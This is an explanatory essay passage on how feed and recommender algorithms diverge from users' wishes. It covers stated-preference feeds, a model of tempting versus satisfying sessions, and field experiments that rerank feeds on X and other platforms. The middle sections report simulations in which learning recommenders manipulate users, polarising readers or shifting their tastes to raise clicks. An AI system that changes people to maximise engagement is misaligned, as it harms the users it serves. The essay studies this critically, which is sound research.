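Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and fewer partisan tweets than the algorithm's timeline.

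But the tweets became less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. So the feed people had asked for was more pleasant partly because it agreed with them. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers picked among them at random. In another version they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more of their own side. This fix is promising, but it adds a goal the users hadn't stated. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the problem. The algorithm had picked about half the pool for engagement, whereas a platform could search millions of tweets for polite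 ones from the other side. Nobody used these feeds, so the exercise can't show whether people would have stayed longer or come back more often.

A later study suggests how the algorithm's choices came to differ from people's wishes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They also measured which values appeared in posts from the accounts these users followed, and which of those posts the algorithm promoted. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in the posts available to them, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

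Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with those values, averaging −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to argue, and code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm with those weights could show people more of the kinds of posts they argue with.

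Epstein and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, and they had little data on it. They analysed 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies if the 6.8% share they report for replies applies here. In a second sample, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but were slightly aligned with Republicans'.

### Identical sessions with different value

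More data on what people do may not reveal what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues show why with a model in which a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app and knows when she has had enough. But whenever an item is tempting, her impulsive side continues to the next one, even if her reflective side wants to stop.

After each item there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more, and a probability $p$ that the item tempts her to continue regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ "moreishness". While she wants more, each item is worth $v$ to her on average, and it costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. Once she has had enough, she still pays the cost but gets nothing in return. Her average session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

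$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as $S$ isn't negative, in which case she stays away. In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers the rest.

Take two invented feeds with $v$ = 4 and $W$ = 1:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Average items per session | Items she wanted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
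| Moreish feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so the two feeds have the same distribution of session lengths as well as the same average. The platform can't tell them apart by length, however many sessions it records, even though one is worth seven times as much to her as the other.

Suppose the platform now makes the moreish feed more tempting. When $p$ reaches about 0.86, sessions average eight items and her net benefit is zero. If $p$ rises further, she stops opening the app. A short-sighted platform might go past that point, seeing engagement rise steadily until she leaves. A platform that planned ahead would stop just before it and keep her as a user, but she would be no better off than if the app didn't exist.

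Surveys can provide information missing from the session data. If the platform asked people how many items they had meant to watch, the answers would average five for the satisfying feed and two for the moreish one. It could also ask how people felt after sessions of different lengths. In the satisfying feed, longer sessions leave people better off on average, while in the moreish feed the benefit starts to fall once sessions pass a certain length.

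Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising unwanted use alone, because it would be zero if nobody visited. Some content is both tempting and valuable, and slightly more tempting content can add enough value to justify some extra unwanted use. They also suggest looking at how many people choose to visit, because in their model people make that decision reflectively. The evidence on habit and self-control makes this measure less reliable for real apps.

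### Gaining clicks by changing the user

The user in that model has fixed tastes. If recommendations can change people's tastes, replacing clicks with survey answers would not remove a planner's incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a planner that could do this with political news. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. They assumed that articles from the opposing side gradually made people more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a rate of 75%.

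The planner would use this because it can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises her click rate on left-wing ones by 3.5 percentage points (an invented number). Showing her 30 left-wing articles brings 12 clicks on average. Showing her ten right-wing articles first brings only one click but raises her rate on left-wing ones to 75%, so the 20 left-wing articles that follow bring another 15. The second plan gets 16 clicks in total, although it is behind until the 19th recommendation. It works like the tutorial for the photo-editing novice, except that it increases political hostility instead of skill.

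The planner in the simulation used Q-learning, which learns the Q-function by trial and error. With left-wing users, it mostly used the first quarter of its recommendations to learn what they liked, the second quarter to show them right-wing articles, and the second half to show them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change, it recommended what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

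Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the planner with a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the time and then stuck to the source with the best record. The rule earned about as much reward as the planner. So a platform might gain very little from polarising people this way, but the planner learned to do it every time the researchers retrained it.

### Putting a price on changed tastes

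In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the planner could gain by making users more predictable. Tastes were points on a circle, and users started out close together. In two other parts of the circle, people chose less randomly, so the planner could more easily show them something they would engage with. It moved users towards those tastes.

The researchers proposed a way to estimate these shifts before a company releases a new recommender:

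1. Train a neural network on past recommendations and choices. It estimates a person's current tastes, and it learns by checking how well those tastes predict her next choice.
2. Let the new recommender pick a list, and use the network to simulate what she would choose from it.
3. Add that choice to her history and repeat, to see where her tastes end up.

They then needed a standard for judging the result, and used two. One was the tastes people started with. The other was the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers call "natural" shifts. If a recommender has pushed people far from these tastes, the items they now choose will score badly by them. The penalised reward adds both scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight:

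| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Planner, engagement only | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, penalised reward | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Planner, penalised reward | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Planning ahead reduced the total from 9.7 to 6.3 when the reward was engagement alone, but raised it from 12.9 to 16.1 when the reward included the penalties. In both cases, it made the recommender better at maximising whichever reward it was given. But the planner with penalties got about 30% less engagement than the engagement-only planner, a loss few companies would accept without pressure.

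These results assume that the researchers know exactly how tastes change. When they trained the planners on the neural network's estimates instead, the planner with the penalty still did well, with a true total of 15.5 compared with 3.4 for the planner that maximised engagement. The network ranked the two correctly but estimated the engagement planner's total at 7.2, more than twice its true value. A company relying on such estimates could badly underestimate how much its recommender was changing people's tastes.

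### How much do the simulations show?

In both simulations, the researchers built in the weakness the planner exploited. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would bring more clicks, and that real settings may not have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, but they describe the rule as greatly simplified. The simulations show that a planner can learn to change people if this brings more clicks, but not how often that happens on a real platform.

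Short-sighted recommenders can shift tastes too, and not only in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a contextual bandit that treats tastes as fixed while users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the bandit still learns what people like. But the more it relies on its current estimates instead of exploring, the more it can drive users' tastes apart. This happens without any plan to change tastes, because the bandit recommends what it estimates people like, which makes them like it more, and their clicks then confirm the estimate. Unlike the political planner, though, it would stop showing right-wing articles to a left-wing reader once it learned that she rarely clicks on them.

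### Reranking real feeds

Until recently, only the platforms could test how a different ranking affects people, but researchers can now do it with browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts and sent them to a server for reordering.

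The 1,256 participants saw such posts higher in their feeds than usual, lower than usual, or in the usual order. Those who saw less hostility became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points cooler, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. The extension didn't remove any posts, so the difference came from their order alone. Milli and colleagues note that showing hostile posts lower down didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

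In a later, larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months, with 9,386 participants. Some rankings favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum, or posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

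On average, the rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes. This suggests that X was not showing people the posts that would keep them longest, and that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing attention. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

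The effect on polarisation was small, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, only three of which changed significantly. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. The last survey had fewer than a quarter as many respondents as the first, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that the rankings affected who dropped out.

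Other field experiments have found no effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues cite several that researchers ran with Meta, including one that gave people chronological feeds. They also cite a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithm and a chronological feed. The experiments that did find an effect targeted particular kinds of post, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt straight after reading a tweet, and those feelings may fade before they become lasting attitudes.

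So a ranking can change real people's attitudes a little, which supports one premise of the simulations. None of these experiments tested a planner that learned to change people for the sake of engagement. The news result also counts against Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarisation rule, since adding news from across the political spectrum made people less polarised. (Reputable news may affect people differently from an opponent's opinions.)

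### Wanted and unwanted change

People use tutorials, courses and even music recommendations partly because they want to change. A recommender that never influenced anyone would be useless to a novice, so the difficulty is telling changes people want from changes that only serve the system.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's formal definition of user tampering covers any planning that relies on changing users' preferences, whether or not the change is good for them. A recommender exploits user tampering if it recommends anything different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices had no effect on users' later preferences. The tutorial planner meets this definition if becoming skilled counts as a change in preferences, because it would show the clip if tutorials never made anyone skilled.

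Carroll and colleagues' standards have a similar problem. Judging a recommender by users' initial tastes penalises almost all learning. Comparing it with random recommendations allows some change, but a novice who saw tutorials in random order might never become skilled, so a good course would look like an unnatural influence. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they want to flag suspicious shifts for closer examination, even if some turn out to be harmless.

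Freezing the system's model of a user's tastes would remove its incentive to change those tastes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

Another approach is to ask the user, but the timing matters. If a feed has made her more partisan, she may approve of the change because she now judges it as a partisan. Asking her beforehand avoids this, but people can't always foresee what they would be glad to have learned. The evidence is stronger if she asked for the change in advance and still approves of it after learning how the recommender caused it. The novice who signed up to learn photo editing would probably meet both conditions, while the left-wing reader who got ten right-wing articles to make her angrier probably would not.

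It also helps to look for benefits outside the service. A person who has learned to edit photos can do it in any program, and a test can confirm that she has the skill. If the only sign of a change is that she clicks more often on the same platform, there is little reason to think the change helped her. A platform could check for such effects by keeping a random group of users on a different ranking for a year or more, as Facebook does with ads, and comparing their skills, attitudes and satisfaction with those of other users.

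Even with good measurements, people can disagree about whose wishes should count. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment agreed to take part, but they had not asked to feel warmer towards the other party. Adding news to the ranking produced one of the clearest falls in polarisation, at 0.044 standard deviations, but also the largest reported decline in users' experience, at 0.068. Whether a recommender would keep the added news therefore depends on whether it is rewarded for reducing polarisation or for improving users' experience.
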